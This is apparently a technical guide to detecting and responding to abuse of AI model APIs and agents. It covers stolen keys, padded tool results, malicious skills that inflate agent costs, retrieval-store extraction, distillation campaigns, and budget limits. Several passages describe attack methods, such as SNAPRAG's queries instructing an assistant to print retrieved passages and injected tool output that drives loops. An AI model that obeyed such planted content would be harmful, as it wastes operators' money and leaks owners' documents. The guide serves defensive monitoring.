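| Repeated calls | Same request and same result | Something changes each time and every call succeeds | An agent may be reading a long list page by page |
| Errors | Timeouts or error codes come before the extra calls | No errors | An attacker can cause errors on purpose |
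| Size of tool results | Normal | Much larger than the data requires | Some records really are long |
| Text of tool results | Ordinary error messages | Requests for more calls or for unrelated work | Honest tools often suggest a next step |

If the company has a saved copy of a normal tool result, the investigator can rerun the task with that copy in place of the suspicious result. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by removing the padding before the next model call. The final input was then within eight tokens of the final input in a harmless session, and the agent still completed the task. This kind of test can show that a tool result caused the increase, but not whether anyone intended it.

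The wording of a tool's result doesn't show whether the tool is malicious either. *OverServe* (2026) tests attacks in which a tool and a prompt work together to increase an agent's resource use. Its AI reviewer, which checks the tool's code, is instructed that tools normally suggest using other tools to fix a problem and then checking again. A legitimate tool and a malicious one could therefore return the same message and leave the same trace.

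An attack can also work by triggering a fault. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can send an agent ordinary inputs, such as documents, links or support tickets, but cannot change its code. If one of those documents sets off an endless retry, the trace may be identical to one caused by an accidentally damaged file. Repetition across sessions is then the best remaining evidence. Five damaged files from five customers are probably accidents, but if one new account sends five different files that each trigger the same loop, someone has probably found the bug and is using it.

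## Recognising bulk extraction of documents and model behaviour

Copying attacks can consist entirely of short, cheap sessions that end normally, so the checks for loops and padded results would miss them. But the attacker needs many answers. Some attackers try to copy a private document store through an assistant that retrieves from it. Others collect a model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but most providers forbid customers from using distillation to build a competing model.

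### Why the bill can look normal

Suppose a publisher sells answers from a private archive of 10,000 passages, each about 500 tokens long. Its assistant retrieves five passages per question and answers 5,000 questions a day. Each question uses 4,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, which cost about 4 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, so the publisher spends about $200 a day. A competitor who sends 200 questions a day for ten days adds $8 a day, or 4%, which is easy to mistake for a slightly busier week.

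The bill rises more if the competitor gets the assistant to repeat the passages word for word. Five passages come to 2,500 output tokens, so each question costs about 13 cents and the daily bill goes up by $26, or 13%. A busy day could still cause a rise like that, but the answers on the competitor's account are more than 12 times the usual length, so an alarm on answer length for each account would catch this.

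An attacker who settles for ordinary answers avoids even that change. The monitor then has to use the IDs in the retrieval records to check which passages the assistant retrieved.

### Measuring how much of a store someone has reached

| Measure | How to calculate it | Effect of bulk copying | Harmless cause of the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Distinct passages retrieved for one identity, divided by all passages in the store | Keeps rising | An audit or a long research project |
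| New-passage rate | Share of recently returned passages that the identity had not retrieved before | Stays high for longer than usual | A new user |
| Query overlap | Passages that two queries have in common, divided by all distinct passages they returned | Stays near zero | A user with wide interests |
| Retrievals per answer | Searches run, or passages returned, for one answer | Rises if the attacker asks for long lists | A complex question or a new search setting |

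For example, if one query returns passages 1 to 5 and the next returns passages 4 to 8, they share two of the eight passages, an overlap of 0.25.

If each query returns *k* of the store's *N* passages, and the queries are spread evenly, the expected coverage after *q* queries is

coverage = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*q*</sup>.

For the publisher, *k* is 5 and *N* is 10,000, so 2,000 queries reach 1 − 0.9995<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 63%, of the archive. They return 10,000 passages in total, but more than a third are repeats.

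The new-passage rate becomes less useful as the copying goes on. It starts at 100% and falls to about 61% after 1,000 queries and to 37% after 2,000. An attacker can also lower it by mixing in popular questions. Coverage is harder to disguise, because those questions don't reduce the number of passages already retrieved.

### Splitting the work over 40 accounts

If the competitor spreads the 2,000 queries over 40 accounts, each account sends only 50, or five a day for ten days. The bulk-retrieval alarm in the starter set goes off when a user retrieves ten times the median number of documents in a day. If a typical subscriber asks one question a day and gets five passages, the threshold is 50 passages a day. Each of the competitor's accounts retrieves only 25, so none of them sets off the alarm.

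The table compares these accounts with 40 ordinary subscribers who also ask 50 questions each. It assumes that four of the five passages returned to an ordinary subscriber come from the 500 most popular ones, and the fifth from anywhere else in the archive.

| | 40 ordinary subscribers | 40 copying accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per account | 50 | 50 |
| Distinct passages per account | About 215 | About 247 |
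| Passages that two accounts have in common | About 55 | About 6 |
| Distinct passages for the whole group | About 2,300 (23%) | About 6,300 (63%) |

No sensible threshold separates 215 passages from 247, but the group totals are easy to tell apart. The monitor therefore has to add up retrievals across related accounts as well as for each account.

The number of passages an account has in common with other subscribers is also useful, because the monitor can calculate it before anyone knows which accounts belong together. Ordinary subscribers keep returning to the same popular subjects, and the copying accounts mostly don't. A specialist with unusual interests would also have a low number, so it is only a reason to look for related accounts. If the competitor used 2,000 accounts with one query each, none would have enough history for this comparison, and only a group total would help.

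### What extraction experiments found

In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) attacked five test systems that each held 1,000 documents. Every query included an instruction to print the retrieved text. The attack program made new queries from each document it copied, replacing words until the text's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) was far from the embeddings of the original and of earlier queries based on it. The new queries tended to reach parts of the store that the program hadn't reached before. The program didn't need its own LLM to write them.

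On two of the systems, 1,000 queries recovered 92.1% and 96.9% of the documents. On the other three, 2,000 queries recovered 68.5% to 79.3%. Copying half of a store took 208 to 997 queries. If the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the store, copying half of the publisher's archive would take roughly 2,000 to 10,000. The formula above gives about 1,400, so it somewhat overestimates how fast a real attacker would progress.

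Coşğun and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, as a defence. It checked each prompt before the assistant answered and each answer before the attacker received it. It blocked 1.2% to 40.8% of the queries, depending on the system, but the attack still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents.

The test let the attacker continue after any number of blocked queries, but a real operator could suspend an account after, say, ten. If blocks were spread evenly, the attack would then last about 25 queries on the system that blocked the most and more than 800 on the system that blocked the least. Without the guard, the attack copied half of the latter system's store in 208 queries. Counting blocked queries is therefore useful, but some systems block too few for operators to rely on the count.

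RAGCrawler, an attack that Coşğun and colleagues ran for comparison, sends questions that get ordinary answers. It uses an LLM and a map of the topics found so far to choose each question. With 1,000 queries it reached between 38% and 84% of the documents, but it copied at most 1% of them closely enough to count as recovered text. A filter that compares answers with the stored text would find almost nothing, though the answers could contain much of the documents' information.

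*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates retrieval from generation for a similar reason. An attack can retrieve many different documents without getting the model to repeat them, or retrieve few and still leak a lot of text. A monitor that tracks both coverage and answer length can detect either kind of attack.

Coşğun and colleagues calculated coverage from the test systems' own retrieval logs, which an operator can read but an attacker can't. They counted only queries that produced a useful answer. An operator should count every query, because the guard in this experiment ran after retrieval, so even a blocked query would leave a record of the documents it reached. The researchers used the logs to score the attacks, so the results don't show how many ordinary users a coverage alarm would flag.

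### Distillation campaigns

Coverage has no direct equivalent for a model, because nobody can list everything a model might answer. Providers instead look for volume, repetition and links between accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It gives different evidence for each:

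- **DeepSeek** (more than 150,000 exchanges) sent synchronised traffic from accounts with identical patterns of use and shared payment methods.
- **Moonshot AI** (more than 3.4 million) used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax** (more than 13 million) moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The timing of the campaign also matched the company's public product plans.

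Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The Taiwanese news service 台灣產經新聞網 reports in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) that Anthropic gave an earlier count in a June letter to two US senators.

Dividing the exchanges by accounts and days shows how much the campaigns differed:

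| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Alibaba, June letter | About 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one period | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

An alarm on single accounts might detect Alibaba's busiest day, but it would be unlikely to detect Moonshot's six requests per account per day. The average user on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied sent about 53 requests a day, although a few very heavy users probably raise that average. Moonshot's 30,000 requests a day would also have added less than 0.2% to that platform's total.

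The content of Moonshot's requests would have looked normal too. According to Anthropic, they came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. Moonshot passed their questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Real customers ask varied questions, so a search for repeated prompts could easily miss these requests. Moonshot may not have saved every exchange, so the number of exchanges may overstate how much training data it collected.

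Alibaba's requests were easier to recognise because each contained the same added instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. Another company first tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to try to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude refused most of them, and the company then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. A cluster of refused requests about a model's reasoning can therefore be an early warning of such a campaign.

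Other US developers have reported similar activity. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to the legal news site Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI has accused China-based firms of wide-scale distillation.

China's government rejects the accusation. Its foreign ministry called similar claims in an April 2026 White House memo "slander", according to 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*, which relays an Ars Technica report. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, a security industry association, said such beliefs were shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

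Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its two statements describe the account records without reproducing them, so outsiders can't check its counts or the names it attaches to each campaign. But the NSA, CISA and FBI reached a similar conclusion in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), which names six companies. A monitor only has to establish that certain accounts are working together, which is easier than proving who is behind them.

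### Grouping related accounts

NSA, CISA and FBI advise model developers to watch for accounts that use an unusual amount for their subscription, new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. These checks apply to one account at a time, and attackers can work around them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, notes that the Chinese firms spread requests across pools of premium accounts to avoid usage limits.

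To find such a pool, a monitor can link accounts that share a payment card, network address, sign-up time or unusual prompt. It then treats the linked accounts as one identity and calculates their combined queries, tokens and coverage. Any 40 accounts will reach more documents than one, so the publisher could compare the pool's coverage with how much of the archive random sets of 40 subscribers reach in the same period.

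Linking accounts by a widely shared feature can group thousands of unrelated users. Everyone at a university may share one network address, for example, and their combined coverage would be high without any attack. Rare features are better evidence, so a payment card used by three accounts should count for much more than an address used by 3,000. Requiring two unrelated features before linking accounts also helps prevent false links.

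Attackers try to remove these links. Anthropic found that one of Alibaba's pools, with nearly 5,000 accounts, used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. The monitor then has to rely more on behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is unremarkable on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Fingerprints designed to match near-copies can find these variations.

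Timing can also reveal links between accounts. When Anthropic banned the first Alibaba pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. A provider could look for accounts whose use jumps within hours of a ban, especially if they send the same kinds of prompts as the banned accounts. A rapid move to a new model is weaker evidence, because ordinary customers also try new models on release day.

Resale services make grouping harder. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. The mixing lowers the share of suspicious prompts on each account but not their number. If a template appears 10,000 times across a group, adding 90,000 ordinary requests reduces its share to 10% without changing the count. An alarm should therefore use the count as well as the share.

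Some campaigns also use several providers, so each provider has only part of the evidence. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between them compare their records. A company that offers the same private documents through a website, a chat assistant and an API has a smaller version of this problem, and should calculate coverage across all three.

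### Researchers, evaluators and search indexers

The main objection to these alarms is that honest users can produce the same patterns. A researcher testing a model may send thousands of prompts about the same ability, all built from one template. A search indexer, which reads documents so that people can find them later, is supposed to reach the whole store with as few repeats as possible, so its coverage would be higher than that of any attack in the SNAPRAG experiments.

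Training on another model's answers can also be legitimate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. It says that safeguards are hard to balance against legitimate use because the same method serves both purposes. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that the phrase "distillation attack" will taint a technique that academic and commercial developers depend on, but accepts that some Chinese labs are hacking or jailbreaking APIs and that stopping them is important. The disagreement is mostly about how widely to apply the label, which usage data can't settle because the same 10,000 answers might go into a published evaluation or a rival product.

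Operators can give such users verified accounts with agreed quotas. Before starting, a researcher tells the operator who will run the test, when, on which model or documents, and with roughly how many queries. The monitor then compares the account's activity with that plan instead of with ordinary users' activity. For a document store, the quota should limit distinct passages as well as queries, because 500 evenly spread queries could otherwise reach about 22% of the publisher's archive. The quota also has to cover all the researcher's accounts together, or the researcher could exceed it by splitting the work between them.

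Indexers are simpler to handle because the company can give each one its own service account, a fixed schedule and direct access to the stored files. An indexer then doesn't need to query the assistant, so the retrieval of nearly every document through the assistant can't be dismissed as routine indexing.

An attacker can pose as a researcher to get a verified account. Anthropic says attackers most often exploited the routes for education, security research and startups to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has strengthened its checks on all three. A verified account should therefore have a higher threshold, not an exemption, and the monitor should still look for links between it and other accounts.

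Registration can also distort honest evaluations, because someone who wants to test how a provider treats ordinary customers can't announce the test without risking special treatment. Small anonymous tests will usually stay below any reasonable threshold. For larger tests, the evaluator could register with a third party. If the provider flags a group of accounts, the third party can confirm that they belong to a known evaluation, so the provider doesn't need to know in advance which accounts they are.

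## Responding to an alarm

Whoever receives an alarm has to find the cause and limit the loss, and the rate of spending should decide which comes first. In the $100,000-a-day thefts that Sugue reports, every ten minutes of investigation would cost about $700. A looping agent that wastes $2 an hour can wait until morning. One rule for on-call staff is to slow or stop the calls before investigating if another half-hour of calls would cost more than the interruption.

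### Triage questions

These questions run roughly from the quickest to answer to the slowest.

1. **Did the price or the volume change?** The engineer compares dollars with the raw counts of uncached, cached and output tokens for each model. If no count has changed, the cause is a price rise or a lost discount, which rules out theft and inflated work. If total input is steady but less of it comes from the cache, someone has probably edited the system prompt. Attackers can also write requests that avoid the cache, so the engineer should find the edit before closing the alarm.
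2. **Did one identity change, or all of them?** A simultaneous rise on every key makes a stolen key unlikely. Likelier causes are a release, an outage or a tool that every session uses. A rise on one key rules out most company-wide changes but leaves theft, an unusual customer and a faulty program. If every known key looks normal and the account's total has still risen, the engineer should look for new keys, unfamiliar regions and newly linked projects.
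3. **Was there a release, a model switch, a cache failure or a planned job?** Both the time and the size have to fit. If a new version used 1.4 times as many tokens in testing and the key is now using six times its normal amount, the release explains only a small part of the rise. For a planned job, the engineer needs the name of the job and its owner. "Probably an evaluation" isn't enough, because METR missed its theft for three weeks partly because its staff were used to odd errors from evaluations.
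4. **Do the network, model and prompts fit the key's owner?** If all three fit, an outsider with a copied key is unlikely. An inflation attack is still possible, because the company's own software makes those calls.
5. **Are tasks being completed?** If completed tasks rose in step with tokens, the company is probably just busier. If tokens tripled and completions stayed flat, the extra tokens went to waste, failures or someone else's work. A high completion rate doesn't rule out an attack, since several inflation attacks leave the answers correct, so the engineer should also check the cost per completed task.

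For the fourth question, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action*, a guide to one of the security company's alerts, tells investigators to check the identity, network address and client program behind a call, and to find out whether and when someone turned off logging. If logging stopped at 2 a.m., the lack of strange prompts in the logs after that time is not evidence that none were sent.

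An incident-response guide from AWS describes a case where the owner's normal work was the best clue. An attacker used a flaw in a web application to get temporary credentials for the server's role, then tried and failed to create a user called "adm1n". Six minutes later the attacker signed in to AWS's website. Eighty minutes after that, the attacker listed Bedrock's models in a different region, then called one within six minutes. The call used 944 input tokens and 126 output tokens, far too few to set off a spending alarm. But the web server had no business reason to use Bedrock, so a single call was enough to show misuse.

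Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes a rule that raises an alarm when a long-term key lists models and calls one within 15 minutes. The rule targets long-term keys because most legitimate Bedrock programs use short-lived credentials. The timing in AWS's case fits the rule, but the attacker had short-lived credentials, so the rule would have missed the attack. An engineer therefore shouldn't treat short-lived credentials as a sign that the caller is legitimate.

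### Harmless causes

| Harmless cause | Quickest check | Keep investigating if |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise or lost discount | Compare raw token counts before and after | Any count rose too |
| Cache failure | Compare the cached share of input, then look for an edit to the system prompt | Nobody edited the prompt |
| New release | Group usage by agent version | The old version rose as well |
| Model switch or higher thinking effort | Compare the models that answered and the reasoning tokens per call | No developer made the change |
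| Planned evaluation or nightly job | Find it on the calendar and phone its owner | Use continues after the job ends |
| Busy day | See whether sessions rose while tokens per session stayed flat | A few new accounts produced the rise |
| Outage with retries | See whether errors came before the extra calls | The calls continue after the service recovers |
| One very long document | Sort sessions by input tokens | Other documents from the same account do the same |
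| Duplicate records | Look for repeated response IDs | The provider's count rose too |
| Clock change | Compare with the hours on either side | The excess lasts more than an hour |
| Approved maintenance program | Match its identity to a planned change | It calls models as well as changing settings |

Once the engineer has confirmed that a maintenance program caused the alert, Elastic suggests excluding the program's identity from the alert rule. The exclusion should cover only the actions the program normally performs, or an attacker who steals the program's key will also be exempt.

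### Graded responses

A weak alarm may justify only a message to the key's owner, while a fast theft justifies cutting off the key at once.

| Response | Effect on spending | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the owner | None until someone acts | A few minutes of the owner's time |
| Slow the identity down | Falls to whatever the new rate limit allows | Customers wait longer |
| Require approval | Pauses until a person agrees | Unattended jobs stall |
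| Switch to a cheaper model | Each token costs less | Worse answers, perhaps more steps |
| Stop the session | Ends for that task | Unfinished work may be lost |
| Revoke the key | Ends for every program using the key | All those programs stop |

Slowing an identity down is useful when spending is fast and the cause is unclear. A thief spending $1,715 an hour, as in the Gemini theft in Mexico, would spend about $860 during a half-hour investigation. Limiting the thief to a tenth of that rate would reduce the loss to about $86. Google Cloud takes a similar approach to suspected misuse on its platform, according to the technology news site IT Brief. It throttles the malicious traffic while legitimate use continues, and suspends a project only as a last resort.

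*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences, recommends reducing what a suspect agent can do on its own. The operator can pause tools that make changes, have the agent simulate its actions, or require a person to approve them. The approval request should show how much the session has cost, because the fortieth search in a loop, seen by itself, looks as harmless as the first.

Switching to a cheaper model partway through a long session can raise the cost, because the new model can't use the old model's cache. Suppose a session's history is 97,000 tokens. Reading it from Claude Fable 5.2's cache costs about 2 cents per call. A model that charges only $1 per million uncached tokens would cost nearly 10 cents to read it the first time. Switching also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen provider key, since the thief chooses which model to call.

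Revoking credentials works only if the attacker can't get new ones. In AWS's case, the attacker could have used the flawed web application to get another set, so the team also had to fix how the server issued credentials. *SoK* recommends that responders who stop a session revoke its short-lived credentials but preserve its state, so that investigators can see what the agent was doing.

### When limits act automatically

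An automatic cut-off limits the loss even when no one is available to respond, but an attacker can trigger it to deny service, as with serverless functions. Suppose the online shop handles 3,000 support sessions a day for about $192 and sets a daily cap of $400 in its gateway. An attacker then needs to waste only $208 to shut off the assistant for every customer. At $3.40 a session, the highest attack cost in *Persistent Billable State*, that takes 62 sessions.

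The usual reply is to set separate limits for each identity and session. With a limit of $0.50 per session, the attacker needs 416 sessions. If each customer also has a limit of $1 a day, the attacker needs 208 accounts, and an abusive account that reaches its limit loses only its own access. The shop still needs an overall cap in case someone creates hundreds of accounts, but it can set the cap higher and reserve part of it for established customers.

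Separate limits for each session don't help much when the attack comes through a tool that all sessions share. If an attacker pads the replies from the order database, every customer's session may hit its limit and stop. It is better to disable that tool or shorten its results, so that the assistant can still answer questions that don't need an order record.

Agents that run in parallel can also exceed a shared budget. Suppose $1 is left and five agents each plan to spend 80 cents. If all five check the balance before any of them records its spending, together they spend $4. Khan (2026) tested this kind of race in *Token Budgets*. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected budget and in none of the 30 runs with a lock that let only one agent update the balance at a time.

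The fix is to reserve the most a call could cost before sending it, then release what it doesn't use. This needs a reliable upper limit on the cost, but Khan warns that for some reasoning models, the output limit doesn't cover the hidden reasoning tokens that the provider bills. Estimates can also be too cautious. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what calls actually cost, so a session near its spending limit might refuse a call that would have stayed within it.

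Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 software frameworks. The reports come from public GitHub issues, so they show that the problem recurs in independently written software but not how often it happens.

### Tests of run-time limits

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues tested four limits that the agent's own software checks before it sends the next model call. Their middle setting was:

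| Limit | Stops the session at |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 input tokens in one turn, or 50,000 in the session |
| Context growth | More than 10,000 new input tokens since the last call, or more than 2,000 if that is over three times the first input |
| Further calls | Five tool-using turns in a row, three tool calls in one turn, or 15 in total |
| Total spend | $0.10 |

In tests on recordings of 41 attacks, the limits stopped every attack at the strict, middle and relaxed settings. The limit on context growth contributed most. Without it, five of the six types of attack lasted two to four turns longer, and 4.2 to 14.7 times as much of the attack got through.

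Recorded attacks can't adapt to the limits, so the team also built six sequences designed to stay below the growth limit. The other limits stopped all six, at a cost of no more than about $0.105 each. In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two. On a separate system, the limits blocked all 10 attack sessions and let all 20 harmless tasks finish.

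Those 20 tasks had only four steps each. Longer tasks fared worse. The limit on consecutive tool turns had interrupted all 60 long workflows, and the spending limit also stopped long tasks on its own. In a test with only the spending limit switched on, 24 tasks of ten steps each had a budget of $0.10. Thirteen finished, and the limit stopped nine that had completed nine of their ten steps. When the software could release up to $0.16 after checking the agent's progress, 22 finished and the limit stopped none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the larger budget alone might explain the improvement. Either way, the tight limit saved little money. The total cost per completed task was about 18 cents with the fixed budget and 12 cents with the larger one.

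Software can also shorten old tool results instead of stopping the session. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 10 with one provider and 11 with another when the software replaced the old text with short summaries. When it deleted the text instead, they completed only two with each.

Few tools come with such protections. Zhang and colleagues read all the code in 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and related software, and found a working safeguard in 17. Only one repository limited cost, and none had all four kinds of limit. Some operators may set limits outside the code, which this audit would miss. The maintainers of MCP's Python SDK replied that limiting what goes back to the model is the host application's job, so a company that builds an agent should plan to set the limits itself.

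#### Budgets for each part of a task

A single spending limit doesn't show which part of a task is wasting money. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into subtasks in advance and gives each one a token budget based on harmless runs and the size of its first request. A gateway reserves tokens before every model call. Retrying or renaming a subtask doesn't give it a new budget. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the software freezes it and can retry it with a separate recovery budget that can't be refilled. The software accepts a subtask as complete only after checking the result in the business's own records.

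They compared this system with an agent that had the same subtask list but none of these controls, using customer-service tasks such as airline and retail requests. The results below are for a Qwen model under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Average tokens without controls | With controls | Change | Tasks completed, without and with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 percentage points lower with controls |
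| Repeated padding | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| Repeated timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | 43% and 48% |

The controls saved little on timeouts, partly because the attack was weak and raised token use by only about 22% over the normal 179,400. On harmless tasks, the controls left Qwen's completion rate unchanged at 76% and added 0.2% to its token use.

Across all attack strengths, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery budget and 21% to 31% without it. A company that adds hard budgets should plan for what happens after one runs out. Chen and colleagues' method needs a known list of subtasks and a reliable way to check each one, so it suits processing refunds much better than open-ended programming.

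#### Limits on output

Zheng and Chen tried a simpler defence against their malicious skills, limiting output to twice what each task normally needs. Total token use fell to between 1.24 and 1.39 times normal, but agents completed only 48% to 68% of tasks, compared with 80% to 92% under the same attacks without the limit.

The skill's pointless checks count toward the limit just as the work the user wanted does, so the agent may use up its allowance on the checks. Zheng and Chen tested the limit only with malicious skills, so their results don't show how often it would interrupt ordinary work. It would probably do so sometimes, because harmless runs of the same task vary so much in cost. Removing the skill solves the problem better than tightening the limit.

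### A worked incident

Suppose someone copies the provider key behind the shop's support assistant and spends $20 a minute with it. The key normally costs about $200 a day, so its fast-spending alarm is set to go off at $400 in an hour. The provider's data arrives five minutes late. The gateway's daily cap has no effect because the thief calls the provider directly.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
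|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:50 | The thief starts using the key | |
| 03:15 | The alarm wakes the on-call engineer; the thief has spent $500 | The monitor, automatically |
| 03:20 | The engineer finishes triage and disables the key; the loss is $600 | The engineer, under a standing rule |
| 03:30 | The assistant returns with a new key | The engineer |
| 03:35 | The engineer copies the evidence to a separate account | The engineer |
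| 04:00 | The engineer opens a security case and a billing case with the provider | The engineer, who then phones the incident lead |
| 09:00 | The team looks for other stolen credentials and considers whether it must notify anyone | The incident lead, with the privacy officer |
| Monday | Developers find the key in the code of a public web page and remove it; finance disputes the charges | The incident lead and the finance manager |
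| Two weeks later | The incident closes | The incident lead |

Triage takes five minutes because the first questions have clear answers. Token use rose along with spending, usage changed on only one API key, and the calendar shows no release or job to explain the increase. The provider also recorded thousands of calls that never passed through the gateway.

The engineer could have kept the assistant running by installing the new key before disabling the old one, which would have taken ten more minutes and cost another $200. The assistant handles about 11 sessions an hour at that time, so disabling the key at once affects about two customers. On a weekday morning, it would affect nearly 40. The shop should decide in advance how much service the engineer can interrupt without permission, because waiting for a manager to wake up costs $20 a minute.

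**Evidence.** The engineer saves the provider's usage by minute, the gateway's records, the cloud activity log, and the current keys, permissions and spending limits. If an agent were involved, the engineer would also save its prompts, tool calls and retrieved documents. *SoK* recommends tamper-evident logs with synchronised clocks. The engineer copies everything before anyone rebuilds a server and before the provider can suspend the account, because suspension can block access to usage data. AWS notes that its activity log records a call's token counts, but that nobody can recover the prompts and answers unless the customer had already turned on Bedrock's separate prompt logging.

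**Other access.** The morning team checks whether the thief gained any access beyond the stolen key. AWS's *What do I do if I notice unauthorized activity* lists what to look for in a cloud account, including unfamiliar resources, new roles and changes to access. The privacy officer needs to know whether the key could reach customers' data. A key that can only call models usually can't reach that data, but a cloud role often can.

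The shop asks the provider to confirm that the old key no longer works, keep its records, and supply the network addresses behind the calls. The shop shouldn't wait for the provider to notice the attack. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the Brazilian tyre shop's family writes that Google's automatic warning came two hours after the attack. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, another forum post, describes a faster response. Google suspended the project shortly after a 40-minute burst of charges, but the bill had already reached about $6,000.

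**Disputed charges.** The finance manager sends the provider the case numbers and a short timeline showing the key's normal use, the minute the theft began and the minute the engineer disabled the key. Normal use is good evidence because it makes the theft stand out. In the $6,000 case, the project had been idle for months, so its billing record showed zero and then a single spike. The tyre shop's family opened billing and security cases within hours and also filed a dispute with their bank as a precaution. A bank dispute may lead a provider to restrict the account, so it's worth asking about that before filing one. On AWS, the dispute starts with a support case, which is free for every account owner, according to AWS's *Getting help with your bills and payments* (2025).

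A refund isn't certain, and a decision can take months. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer writes that Google's support staff kept asking for "5 to 7 more business days". Customers whose refunds arrive quickly have less reason to post on a forum, so such posts can't show how long a typical dispute takes.

**Closing the incident.** The incident lead closes the case once every call made with the old key is refused, the web page no longer contains a key, and two weeks of records show no other unexplained use. The team also adds a rule to prevent a repeat, in this case a scan of every web page for keys before publication. *AIR* (2026) describes software that follows a similar process for agents. After containing an incident and repairing the damage, the software guides the agent to write a new rule, then checks the agent's later plans against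 that rule. The shop's billing dispute is still open after two weeks, so the finance manager keeps that case and the evidence file until the provider decides.

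## Testing the monitor, and what resource counts miss

The shop's alarm woke an engineer at 03:15 because the provider's data arrived, the alarm program read the right fields, and the message reached a phone that was switched on. If any of these had failed, the shop might have first learned about the theft from its bill. A team can find such failures in advance by creating the kinds of use that should set off the alarms.

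### Why an alarm may never go off

Broken alarms are common in ordinary security monitoring. CardinalOps, which sells software for checking detection rules, studied more than 13,000 rules in hundreds of SIEM (security information and event management) systems, which collect a company's logs and run rules on them. On average, 13% of the rules could never trigger because of problems such as misconfigured data sources and missing log fields, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025). Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* adds that the share had fallen since 2024. If each of the 12 alarms in the starter set had a 13% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one was broken would be 81%.

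Late data can also keep an alarm from going off. Suppose a program counts refused requests over the past five minutes, but the provider's data always arrives six minutes late. Every check then finds nothing, and the dashboard shows zero, as if no requests had been refused.

### Five tests

A company can test its monitor by replaying a past incident. It takes saved records from a theft or fault, shifts the times to today and feeds them through the alarm program. A company with no past incidents can use published ones. Splunk, which makes security-monitoring software, publishes a rule for detecting refused Bedrock calls, with test data and a program that replays it. Splunk's *Aws Bedrock Claude* also offers synthetic logs of model calls, including a set that imitates abuse across regions. Replayed logs test only the rule, so someone has to make real calls to test the logging as well. Stratus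 Red Team, an attack-simulation tool listed on pkg.go.dev (2024), includes code for calling Bedrock models. The 2024 version uses Claude 3 Sonnet unless the user chooses another model.

To simulate a sudden spike, the tester adds invented calls to a copy of last week's records. An extra million tokens an hour on the shop's support key should set off the hourly alarm at 3 a.m. but not at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. If it goes off at both times, the program is probably using the wrong hour's baseline. The alarm for small lasting rises should catch the daytime spike in about its fourth hour.

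The tester can add a **slow rise** by increasing the key's use by 5% a day. The small-rise alarm should go off by about the fourth day, and the weekly drift check should detect the rise at the third review. If only the weekly check detects it, the small-rise alarm's baseline is probably adapting to the attack.

One test is to make an agent loop. The tester gives the agent its own key, a $5 hard cap, and a tool that always returns "not ready, check again". Suppose the first input is 2,000 tokens and each round adds 250. The session total would pass the 190,000-token alarm on the 33rd call, after about 18 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices with caching. The cap is there to limit spending if the alarm fails. A good model may stop after enough identical replies, in which case a short script can make the calls instead.

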